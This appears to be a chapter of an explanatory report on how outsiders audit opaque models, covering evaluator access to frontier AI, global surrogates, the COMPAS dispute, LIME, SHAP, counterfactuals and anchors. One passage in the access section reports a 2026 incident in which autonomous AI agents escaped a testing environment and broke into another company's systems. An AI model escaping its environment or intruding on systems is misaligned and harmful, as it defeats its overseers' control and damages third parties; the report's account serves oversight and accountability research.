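The simplest defence is to limit the number of queries. This slows down anyone who needs thousands of them, but it does little to protect a simple model, and Oksuz and colleagues add that an attacker can spread queries over several identities. A limit may hinder honest critics more than attackers. Suppose the lender allowed each outsider five test applications and explained every refusal with a counterfactual. A competitor could still copy the rule, but a journalist would have too few results to measure the gap between the areas with any confidence.

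Owners can also make their explanations less exact, with mixed results in the studies that Oksuz and colleagues review. In one, slightly altering the explanations changed the accuracy of the stolen copy by at most 0.65 percentage points. In another, the researchers generated counterfactuals with differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise, and these helped an attacker little more than having no counterfactuals. But vaguer explanations are less useful to applicants. If the lender told Ana that she needed an income of about 34.5, she could reapply with exactly that and be refused again.

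A model owner can also give deeper access to fewer people. Casper and colleagues point out that financial auditors routinely see confidential records under non-disclosure agreements and rules against conflicts of interest, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. An AI company could let vetted auditors examine a model in a secure room on its premises. It could also give them a remote interface that runs almost any white-box test but does not let them copy the weights. The interface would need careful design because outsiders can reconstruct the weights from some intermediate results. Cryptographic proofs that hide the weights may eventually allow some checks without this risk.

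Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also suggest temporary accounts and logs of everything an evaluator does. They think such measures can probably contain the security risks, but will take up the time of staff who may be busy or have no experience with them.

A secure room protects billions of weights much better than it protects the lender's formula, which an auditor could memorise in a minute. The lender would have to rely on the auditor's duty of confidentiality, which would also prevent the auditor from telling Ana the formula. She might learn that an expert had found nothing wrong, but not that her address had counted against her.

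### Who gets access in 2026

According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, regulators have one or the other, and independent researchers, civil society groups and users have black-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun are less optimistic about regulators. They imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has its own logs and the model's supplier has the weights. The regulator arrives afterwards and has only the outputs unless the firm or the supplier cooperates. The two accounts are compatible if regulators often have the power to demand access but have to start work without it.

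Most of the detailed evidence is about the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say that most outside assessments of these companies rely on public information and products. When a company allows more access, it usually negotiates a special contract whose terms rarely become public. It can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. Trade-secret law may strengthen the company's position.

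Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators tend to get days rather than weeks, often with black-box access. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A European Union code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access with minimal information for minor updates, grey-box access with substantial information for big jumps in ability, and white-box access with comprehensive information for the largest advances or when the release decision depends on the results.

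Openness increased little after a serious incident in 2026, when autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Casper and colleagues recommend such on-site work, but the researchers could not query the main model involved, so they lacked even black-box access to it. They could look into seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

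Some companies are now trying embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company with extensive access. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026. Goyal and colleagues see a choice between a few embedded evaluators, who can see a lot, and a larger number of outside auditors, who see less but are more independent. A bill before the US House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits of the leading AI companies.

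People can take part in an evaluation without controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes an international test of AI agents in 2025. Kenya's AI Safety Institute designed tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed an evaluation but did not control the computing power, funding or model access they needed were at most partly independent.

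Anyone can send questions to a public chatbot, but Ana's lender has no public interface. A journalist who wanted to test the lender would have to find people willing to apply for loans and wait for its letters.

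## Surrogate models of a whole classifier

A journalist who has collected enough of the lender's letters can compare refusal rates, but can also try to work out the rule behind them. The usual tool for this is a global surrogate, a simple model that imitates a classifier over all its inputs. Building one takes four steps:

1. Gather inputs. They can be real cases, such as applications that people agree to share, or invented ones if the outsider can query the classifier.
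2. Record the classifier's output for each input. For the lender, this is "approve" or "refuse". It makes no difference whether a borrower later repaid, since the surrogate is supposed to copy the lender's decisions, including the bad ones.
3. Set some of the cases aside, and fit a small decision tree, rule list or formula to the rest.
4. Run the surrogate on the cases set aside and count how often it agrees with the classifier.

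The last step gives the surrogate's fidelity. If f is the classifier, g is the surrogate and x₁ to xₙ are the held-out inputs, then

fidelity = (number of inputs xᵢ for which g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) ÷ n

The held-out cases matter because a big enough tree can match every case used to build it and still do badly on new ones. The fidelity figure also needs a baseline. If a lender approves 90% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody has a fidelity of 90% even though it explains nothing about the lender's decisions.

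This form of the method goes back to TREPAN, an algorithm Craven and Shavlik (1996) presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Most earlier ways of extracting rules from neural networks depended on a particular network design or training procedure. TREPAN only needs to query the network, so it can also imitate other kinds of classifier.

Like other tree-building algorithms, TREPAN splits the cases into smaller and smaller groups, each time using the features that best separate the classes. Ordinary algorithms run short of examples towards the bottom of the tree, but TREPAN generates more cases that meet all the conditions so far and uses the network to label them, so that it has at least 1,000 cases for every split. It always expands next the part of the tree where it could gain the most fidelity, which it finds by multiplying the share of cases that reach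 each point by the share of those on which the tree and the network still disagree.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets and allowed it at most 15 splits per tree. Fidelity ranged from 86% on a DNA task to 96% on predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. An outsider would find TREPAN harder to use, because it needs the network's training data to choose realistic values for the cases it invents. It also draws each feature separately, so some invented cases may combine values in ways that never occur in real life.

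A bigger tree usually has higher fidelity but is harder to read. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, add a third consideration, coverage, which is how much of the input space the surrogate tries to imitate. In their toy example, a tree with seven end points matched 92% of a classifier's outputs, and a tree of the same size that covered only part of the space could do at least as well. Reducing coverage far enough produces a local surrogate, but a surrogate for a tiny region may be of little use even if it is simple and accurate. The journalist is asking about a pattern across all applicants, so coverage has to stay wide, and simplifying the tree will probably reduce its fidelity.

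Rudin gives a formula for a similar trade-off in models that predict real outcomes. It works for surrogates too if disagreements with the classifier take the place of errors. The best surrogate is then the one with the lowest value of

(share of cases on which g and f disagree) + λ × (size of g)

Here λ is the amount of fidelity that the builder would give up to make the surrogate one term shorter.

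### What a high fidelity can leave out

Suppose the journalist's surrogate for Ana's lender approves anyone whose income minus half their debt is at least 20, wherever they live. It is right about everyone in area A, but in area B it approves applicants whose value is at least 20 but below 30, whom the lender refuses. If area B supplies 10% of applicants and 30% of those fall in that band, the surrogate is wrong about 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% of all applicants. Its fidelity is 97% overall but only 70% in area B. The surrogate does not use addresses, so a reader would conclude that the lender treats both areas alike.

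This can happen even if everyone is honest. Adding the area rule might make the surrogate one term longer and remove 3 percentage points of disagreement. A builder who sets λ at 0.05 will leave the rule out, while one who sets it at 0.01 will include it. Because few applicants live in area B, a surrogate can be badly wrong about them and lose little overall fidelity. A journalist who calculated fidelity separately for each area would notice the problem, but would first have to think of dividing the applicants that way.

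Even a surrogate that includes the discriminating feature can make it look unimportant. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, proved this for a common type of decision tree. They imagined a bank that lends only to elves with high salaries and never to ogres. Before the research, they assumed a surrogate tree would reveal such a pattern in one of its first levels.

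The tree-building algorithm chooses each split to give the resulting groups the lowest average Gini index, which measures how mixed a group is. If a bank approves a share p of a group, the index is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². This is 0 if everyone in the group gets the same answer and 0.5 if half are approved.

In one example from Wilhelm and Zweig, six of ten creatures were elves and five had high salaries. Only the three elves with high salaries got loans. Splitting by salary gives a lower average index than splitting by species (0.24 against 0.30), so the tree starts with salary. More generally, if the features are independent and the bank requires a favourable value on every feature, the feature with the rarest favourable value comes first. If most creatures are elves, the split by species therefore moves towards the bottom, and a regulator who limited the tree's depth to keep it readable might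 cut that split off.

Milder discrimination is even harder to see. Suppose that elves and ogres are equally numerous and have the same salaries. A quarter of each species have low salaries and never get loans, a quarter have high salaries and always get loans, and half have medium salaries and get loans only if they are elves. The bank then approves 75% of elves and 25% of ogres. By the paper's formulas, splitting by species leaves an average index of 0.375, but splitting off the low salaries leaves 0.333, so the tree still starts with salary.

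In this example, anyone who compared approval rates would see the discrimination immediately. Wilhelm and Zweig recommend that check when a bank excludes a group completely. Their proofs cover only simple rules and independent features, whereas salary and group membership are often correlated in real data. An owner who chose the cases for the surrogate could exploit these results deliberately, but the same thing can happen by accident.

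### Features that stand in for other features

Surrogates have a different weakness when one feature acts as a proxy for another. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of redlining, in which American lenders left race out of their decisions but used postal codes, which revealed race in segregated cities. Race therefore had no direct influence on these decisions but influenced them indirectly through the postal code.

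Ana's lender could do something similar. Suppose it stopped recording addresses and applied its higher threshold to everyone who applied at a certain branch, which nearly everyone in area B uses. An excellent surrogate would include the branch but not the area. A critic would have to know who uses the branch to see that the rule applies the higher threshold to nearly everyone in area B.

Adler and colleagues measure indirect influence by removing every trace of a feature from the data. They change the other features as little as possible, until nobody could use them to predict the one they are studying. They then run the classifier on the altered data. The drop in its accuracy is the feature's total influence, both direct and through proxies:

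influence of feature i = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the data with i obscured

If the critic doesn't know the right answers, the classifier's own original outputs can take their place.

In a test with artificial data, researchers gave each of 6,000 items a number, A, and added two features that carried the same information, B = 2A and C = −A. They trained a two-class classifier on the items and fitted a surrogate tree to its outputs. The tree matched every output in the training data, but it used only A and gave B and C no importance. When the researchers obscured any one of the three features, the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to about 50%, no better than guessing. A surrogate can therefore have perfect fidelity and still use only one of several features that would have served equally well.

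One study used three real data sets to compare the features that surrogate trees ranked as important with those ranked as important by its own method. The correlation was 0.41, where 1 would be complete agreement. The study takes this as evidence that the two methods closely match overall, but many features could still matter in one ranking and not in the other.

An outsider can use the method only if they can send altered cases to the classifier. The results also need careful interpretation. If people in area B earn less, removing every trace of area from the data also removes some information about income, which the lender has a good reason to use.

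### Auditing a score without queries

Outsiders often cannot query the model and have only a file of past cases. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for this situation. It needs the model's scores for a set of people, some facts about those people, and a record of what they later did.

The researchers fit two readable models to the same file. The mimic model is a global surrogate that predicts the secret model's scores. The outcome model predicts what really happened, for example whether a borrower defaulted. Both have the same form, a sum of separate contributions:

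prediction = constant + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

Each h is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the prediction, and the researchers can add terms for pairs of features. Because the models are sums, a critic can subtract one model's curve for age from the other's. If the mimic's curve is higher at some age by more than chance explains, the secret model may be assigning people of that age more risk than their behaviour justifies. Some scores need rescaling first, since a step from 300 to 350 may not mean the same increase in risk as a step from 400 to 450.

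A plain surrogate could show the journalist that the lender has a higher threshold in area B, but not whether borrowers there default more often. The lender has no repayment records for the people it refused. Nobody in area B with a value between 20 and 30 got a loan, so an outcome model would have to guess from other borrowers whether people in that range would have repaid.

Tan and colleagues first tested the method on models whose workings they at least partly knew. One was a published formula for estimating whether someone stopped by the New York police had a weapon. It gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. The mimic model was given 40 features and recovered exactly those weights. The other was a Chicago police score for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and said that the score used eight of them. The mimic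 model gave weight to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex.

They then examined two models whose workings they did not know. Lending Club, an online lender, had published its risk ratings for loans made from 2007 to 2011. Having a mortgage raised the real risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the American housing crisis, than in later years. The ratings showed a much smaller effect, possibly because the company updated its model slowly.

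The other was the reoffending score COMPAS. The mimic and outcome models matched closely on the effect of previous offences but differed on race. COMPAS appeared to rate African Americans as riskier, and white people as less risky, than later arrests justified. It also appeared to overestimate the risk for women and underestimate it for men. Tan and colleagues caution that the arrests may reflect discrimination and that only 19% of the people in the data were women.

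The COMPAS mimic was also inaccurate, with a typical error of about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A random forest, which is more powerful but less readable, did no better, and training on 3,000 more people hardly helped. The researchers suspected that the file lacked facts that COMPAS uses. If the secret model uses a missing fact that also helps to predict behaviour, the mimic and outcome models should tend to be wrong about the same people. The two sets of errors had almost no correlation for the other three scores, but for COMPAS the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13, small but clearly above zero.

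### The dispute over COMPAS

The COMPAS file came from ProPublica, which obtained the scores through a public records request. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compares the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years. COMPAS had similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants. But according to a summary by Privacy International, *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, it wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders twice as often as white defendants.

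This comparison led to the argument over definitions of fairness. ProPublica's second piece of evidence was in effect a global surrogate. The journalists fitted a formula that predicted the COMPAS score from race, age, sex and criminal history. Race had a large effect in the formula, and they concluded that Black defendants got higher scores than otherwise similar white defendants. They could not check this against the real formula because Northpointe, which owned COMPAS, had told ProPublica which kinds of factor it used but not how it calculated the score. A reply by criminologists, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, argued that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be biased.

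In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) objected more specifically that ProPublica's formula assumed each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gave the same impression by printing an equation for the score in which age is multiplied by a fixed weight.

To test this, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest score at each age. These scores should belong to people with no earlier offences or other factors that raise their risk. If the printed equation were right, the lowest scores would form a straight line when plotted against age. Instead, they formed a curve. The lowest score for general reoffending fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

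This matters for race because the Black defendants in the file were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants. A straight line fitted to such a curve underestimates the scores of the youngest people. A formula that includes race can partly correct for this by adding points for being Black, even if COMPAS does not. When the researchers subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict what was left, including race barely reduced their best model's typical error, from 0.520 to 0.506.

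The objection weakens ProPublica's surrogate but doesn't affect the error rates, which depend only on the scores and the later arrests. To address the error rates, Rudin and colleagues tried a rule that predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. It gave false alarms about 10 percentage points more often for Black defendants than for white ones, because more of the Black defendants were young. The gap for COMPAS was larger, but they think criminal history and other differences between the groups might explain the rest.

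None of this shows that COMPAS is free of racial bias. The researchers had no data on the questions about work and education or those about drug use, which they believed were closely related to race. They also say that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their account of it.

The findings of Rudin and colleagues also conflict with *Distill-and-Compare*, which used much the same data. Tan and colleagues let the effect of age follow a curve, so the objection about straight lines does not apply to them. But their mimic model suggested that COMPAS gives low scores to people aged 18 and 19, while the curve that Rudin and colleagues found is highest for the youngest. Rudin's team attribute the conflict to missing data, because if age is correlated with a factor the data leave out, a surrogate will attribute the effect of both to age. This seems plausible, given how poorly the mimic model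 matched COMPAS, but nobody can settle it without the formula.

Northpointe, now called equivant, eventually responded. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote its explanation that the printed equation was an informal description for practitioners, and that the way COMPAS transforms its variables was beyond the guide's scope. They take this to mean that they were probably right about age. The company also pointed out that they had counted criminal charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, the score seemed more clearly related to criminal history, a link their first paper had called weak.

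Critics and equivant disagreed even about how many facts COMPAS uses. Critics often treated all 137 items on the questionnaire as inputs, but equivant said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of them are not used to predict risk. Rudin and colleagues now put the number for the violence score at 26 or fewer.

The owner of COMPAS could have ended most of these arguments by publishing its scoring method, a page of arithmetic. It says that every agency using COMPAS can already see the full method, but defendants cannot. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but could not prove that it had changed his score.

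### Readable models instead of surrogates

Rudin uses the COMPAS dispute to show what goes wrong when people explain a secret model by building another one. A surrogate with fidelity below 100% gets some of the model's outputs wrong, and even one that matches almost all of them can give the wrong reasons. For example, if a model uses age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race, a surrogate could imitate it fairly well with a rule that predicts arrest because a person is Black. A judge or defendant who read that rule would badly misunderstand the model. Rudin prefers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" and to keep the word "explanation" for accounts of what a model actually computes.

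This distinction is useful, but a critic may be looking for a trend. "The formula uses race" and "Black defendants get higher scores than white defendants with similar records" are different claims. The second can be true when the first is false, so it is a mistake to present evidence for the second as proof of the first. Tan and colleagues include race in their mimic models, even when the original model may not use it, to detect bias that comes through other features.

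Rudin has other reasons for preferring readable models. If something goes wrong, an organisation with a surrogate has two models to check instead of one. Readable models also make it easier for people to combine a score with facts that are not in the database. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so a judge has to allow for it without knowing how much weight the score gives to other factors.

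Craven and Shavlik's results weaken the usual reply that readable models are less accurate, which was one of their reasons for inventing TREPAN. Their neural networks diagnosed heart disease with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for an ordinary decision tree trained on the same patients. But the tree that TREPAN extracted from the network reached 81.8%, so there was a readable model nearly as accurate as the network, which the tree-building algorithms of the time had failed to find.

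Rudin says that newer algorithms are much better at finding such models. One of them produced the three-rule list that performs about as well as COMPAS, and found the best list for the Florida data in less than a minute. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model that was as accurate as the black boxes.

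Rudin also suggests that this might happen often because many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. This is a conjecture, but the results of Tan and colleagues are consistent with it. Their readable outcome models predicted real behaviour about as well as random forests on all four data sets, but readable models were not always as good as random forests at imitating the secret models. For the Chicago police score, a readable replacement would have been easier to build than a readable explanation. On that score's scale of 0 to 500, the readable mimic had a typical error of about 17 points, compared with 14 for the random forest.

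All these examples use tables of recorded facts, as lenders and courts do. Rudin's evidence for images is weaker. It includes a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training pictures, but this network was only approximately as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. Readable models can also take more expertise to build.

Another reply is that Rudin's argument comes too late for people like Ana, whose lender already has a model. Adler and colleagues designed their method for critics of models that are proprietary or that they cannot change. Rudin's argument can still help these critics if they have data on real outcomes. They can fit their own readable model, as researchers did with the Florida data, and if it predicts as well as the secret one, the owner will find it harder to justify the secrecy. Rudin also proposes requiring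 organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate a readable model would be, so that critics would not have to fit one themselves.

The journalist investigating Ana's lender has only the lender's decisions, so a surrogate is still worth building. The surrogate's mistakes may be more informative than its rule. A list of the 3% of applicants whom the surrogate approved and the lender refused would contain nobody from area A.

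## Explaining one decision with local surrogates, Shapley values and counterfactuals

Ana would be on that list, so the journalist's surrogate can't explain why the lender refused her. Other methods start from the individual case. LIME fits a surrogate to invented applicants who resemble Ana. SHAP compares her with another applicant and divides the difference in their results among her features. A counterfactual is a change that would have got her the loan, and an anchor is a rule that fits Ana and similar applicants, whom the lender nearly always refuses. These explanations can all be correct and still differ on whether her address mattered.

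### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It needs only black-box access and has four steps:

1. Invent many applicants by changing Ana's features at random.
2. Send each of them to the classifier and record the output.
3. Give each one a weight, which is higher the more they resemble Ana.
4. Fit a short linear formula to the outputs, counting errors on the most similar applicants most heavily.

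The formula is the explanation. If f is the classifier, x is Ana and z is an invented applicant, LIME looks for the formula g with the lowest value of

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

The sum covers all the invented applicants. D is the distance between an invented applicant and Ana, and the width σ determines how quickly the weight π falls as that distance grows. Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for formulas with up to K features and to infinity for longer ones, which rules them out.

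LIME's developers used 5,000 invented cases per explanation. Each explanation took under three seconds for a large random forest on a laptop, and about ten minutes for a network that classifies images. According to Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, many of the queries are wasted because the invented cases are so far from the real one that their weight is close to zero. Choosing the cases by statistical design instead of at random reduces the number needed. But even a few dozen would be too many for someone who has to submit real loan applications, so in practice LIME is run by either the model's owner or an outsider with black-box access.

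LIME can be useful for finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post gave high weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of its data that the accuracy figure did not reveal.

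The results depend heavily on what counts as near. Suppose LIME gives all its invented applicants Ana's debt of 10, puts half of them in each area and weights them equally. If their incomes run from 30 to 34, the lender approves everyone in area A and refuses everyone in area B, so the formula uses only the address. If the incomes are spread evenly from 2 to 62 instead, the address changes the decision only for incomes from 25 up to 35, a sixth of the range. Living in area B now lowers the formula's output by about 0.17, while an extra 10 of income raises it by about 0.24. An explanation limited to one feature would then give income and leave out the address.

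Experiments show the same sensitivity. *s-LIME* (2022), which proposes an improvement to the method, includes a test on a wine classifier. A width of 0.1 gave every feature a weight of zero, and increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. When Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted local surrogates to a neural network, one feature's weight was positive in a large neighbourhood and negative in smaller ones. Stadler and colleagues report that the usual default width is three quarters of the square root of the number of features, and suspect that this value simply worked best in the developers' own experiments.

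A very narrow neighbourhood can leave LIME with no difference in output to explain. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that if a case is far from the decision boundary, all the invented cases near it get the same output. This would happen to Ana if every invented applicant lived in area B and had an income close to hers. *ExpProof* avoids this by searching outwards for the nearest case with the opposite result and running LIME there.

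The invented cases are also random, so a second run can give a different explanation. Stadler and colleagues say that a feature can even count in favour of an output in one run and against it in the next. However, *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) reports very consistent results from repeating LIME ten times for a system that detects faults in energy equipment.

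For tables of recorded facts, the standard software adds another source of variation by dividing each feature into ranges, four by default, so an explanation might mention an income between 28 and 32.5. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove that, apart from sampling noise, the explanation depends only on which ranges a case falls into, so Ana could get a very different explanation from someone who earned 1 more. They also prove that LIME ignores features the model doesn't use and that, when the model is linear, LIME's weights are proportional to the model's own. But the lender's rule has a sharp threshold, so it is not linear, and they found misleading artefacts for models that divide cases into boxes.

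A LIME explanation therefore summarizes how the output changes, on average, across a particular set of invented applicants. People easily mistake it for the model's own formula, or conclude that the model ignores any feature with no weight. One check is the local R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that LIME's formula reproduces. In the example above, it is about 73% for the wide range of incomes and 100% for the narrow one, yet the formula for the narrow range would suggest that the lender ignores income.

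### Shapley values and SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP on a method game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP needs a reference to compare Ana with, here another applicant. It replaces the reference applicant's features with Ana's one at a time and records how much the model's output changes at each step. The order can affect these changes, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

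If F is the set of features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |F|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value v(S) is the classifier's output for an applicant with Ana's values for the features in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

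We code approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and compare Ana with a reference applicant in area A who has an income of 40 and a debt of 10. The lender approves the reference applicant and refuses Ana, so we have a difference of −1 to divide among income, debt and address. Debt gets none of it because both applicants owe the same. If we change the reference applicant's income to Ana's first, the value falls to 27, which is still enough in area A. Changing the address then turns the approval into a refusal, so address gets the full −1. If we change the address first, the value is 35, which is enough in area B, and income then gets the −1. Averaged over the two orders, income and address get −½ each.

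A different reference gives a different answer:

| Reference applicant, whom the lender approves | Income | Debt | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debt 10, area A | −½ | 0 | −½ |
| Income 40, debt 10, area B | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Income 32, debt 10, area A | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Income 32, debt 4, area B | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Any one of the three features can be given all the blame, depending on the comparison. If the lender compared Ana only with successful applicants in her own area, her address would never appear in the explanation. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give a simpler example, a model that multiplies two numbers. When both numbers are 1, each gets half the credit against a reference of (0, 0), but the second gets all of it against a reference of (1, 0). Sarpong and Commey regard both results as valid because they answer different questions.

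SHAP usually averages over many references. If half of them were like the first row of the table and half like the second, income would get −¾ and the address −¼. The average still depends on who is in the reference group, although it may seem more objective than a single comparison.

SHAP values also depend on which output they explain. Ana's score is 8 lower than the first reference applicant's, entirely because of income. If the lender used the single-threshold version of its rule, income would still get −8 but the address would get −10, even though the decisions would be the same. An outsider who receives SHAP values therefore needs to know the reference and whether the values explain the score or the decision.

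Lundberg and Lee's case for Shapley values rests on a theorem. They consider explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, and they set three conditions:

- The numbers must add up to the difference between the case and the reference.
- A feature that is missing from the case must get zero.
- If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number must not fall.

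Only Shapley values meet all three. However, the proof takes v as given, so it does not determine which reference to use. According to Sarpong and Commey, the choice of v is often the most consequential one.

Researchers also disagree about how to handle correlated features. The calculation above mixes Ana's features with someone else's, which can create applicants who hardly exist in real life. The alternative is to average only over real applicants who share the features already in S. But if people in area B tend to earn less, learning that Ana lives there also lowers her expected income, so the Shapley value for her address includes part of the effect of income. Sarpong and Commey cite researchers who recommend the first approach for almost every purpose, and others who prefer the second for managing risk.

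Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a value for every combination of features. That means eight values for Ana and over a million for a model with 20 features, so most software estimates the result from a sample of combinations. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version for black boxes, is LIME with different weights, chosen so that the fitted formula gives the Shapley values.

Moving would be enough on its own to get Ana the loan, although she could easily read the −½ for her address as meaning that a move would get her only halfway there. The −½ is an average over two orders, and the address changed the decision in one of them. A zero is just as easy to misread, because it may only mean that Ana and the reference applicant live in the same area.

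A feature can also have a low Shapley value even though the fact it records influenced the decision through another feature. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a model to predict defaults from a public file of 32,581 loan applications. SHAP ranked a previous default sixteenth out of 17 features, but the model relied heavily on a loan grade that already reflected the applicant's credit history. Pratama and Tseng point out that an explanation that left out the earlier default could be accurate about the model and still mislead the applicant about the decision.

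### Counterfactuals and anchors

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat finding a counterfactual as an optimisation problem. The change should be as small as possible, and all other features keep their values. They look for the altered case x′ with the lowest value of

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the output the person wanted and d measures the size of the change. The search raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

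The lender would have approved Ana with an income of 35, a debt of 4 or an address in area A, so at least three counterfactuals are true for her. Which of these is the smallest change depends on d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how far a typical applicant is from the median, and adding up the results. Suppose this deviation is 10 for income and 5 for debt. Raising her income by 3 is then a change of 0.3, and reducing her debt by 6 is a change of 1.2, so the search would return the income change. If debts varied more, with a deviation of 30, the second figure would be 0.2 and the search would return the debt change, even though Ana's own circumstances were the same.

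A move from area B to area A has no natural size, so someone has to assign it a number. If that number is large, the search will never suggest changing the address. A lender that knows all three counterfactuals can also choose which one to send the applicant.

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. For white students, the final counterfactuals changed only the exam score. For Black students, they also changed race to white, which revealed that the predictions depended on race. The choice of distance measure also affected the results, and an unscaled measure led the search to propose a grade average of −1.6 for one student.

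However, as Wachter and colleagues stress, a counterfactual that doesn't mention race is no evidence that race was irrelevant. The same applies to Ana's address, which two of her three counterfactuals leave out. The one about debt means only that a lower debt would have been enough to change the decision, though she might take it to mean that her debt was the reason for the refusal.

In real life one change often brings others, so a counterfactual is not a forecast either. If Ana moved to area A and borrowed 16 to pay for it, her debt would be 26 and her value 32 − 13 = 19. The lender would refuse her again, even though the counterfactual about her address was true.

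Anchors instead give conditions under which the result stays the same. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes an anchor as a rule that fits the case in question and has a certain precision. Precision is the share of cases fitting the rule that get the same result, and coverage is the share of all cases that fit the rule. One anchor for Ana is "lives in area B, has an income below 35 and owes at least 10". Anyone who fits this has a value below 30, so the lender refuses them all and the precision is 100%.

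An anchor for Ana with 100% precision must include her address, because otherwise the rule would also fit people in area A with similar finances, whom the lender approves. In this respect, she can learn more from an anchor than from a counterfactual. But if the required precision is lower, the anchor may omit her address. For example, if the lender refused 96 of 100 applicants with an income of at most 32 and a debt of at least 10, a rule with just those two conditions would have a precision of 96% and would leave out the area.

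An anchor gives conditions that are enough for a refusal, but readers may wrongly conclude that anyone who doesn't meet them would get a loan. Someone in area B with an income of 25 and no debt doesn't fit Ana's anchor, but the lender would refuse them too.

### How often the methods disagree

Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP and LIME on their credit model. Eight features appeared in both methods' top ten, but only one appeared in both top threes. Owning a home ranked first in LIME and eleventh in SHAP. The rank correlation for the eight shared features was 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With so few features, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance. Some of the difference between the rankings may come from the samples, since the researchers used 100 applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME.

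The direction of an effect was also unstable. In the SHAP results, income affected risk in the same direction for only 53% of applicants, close to an even split. Pratama and Tseng think this is partly legitimate, because a model can treat the same income differently depending on the loan size. But a statement about how income affected one applicant's risk can't be applied to another.

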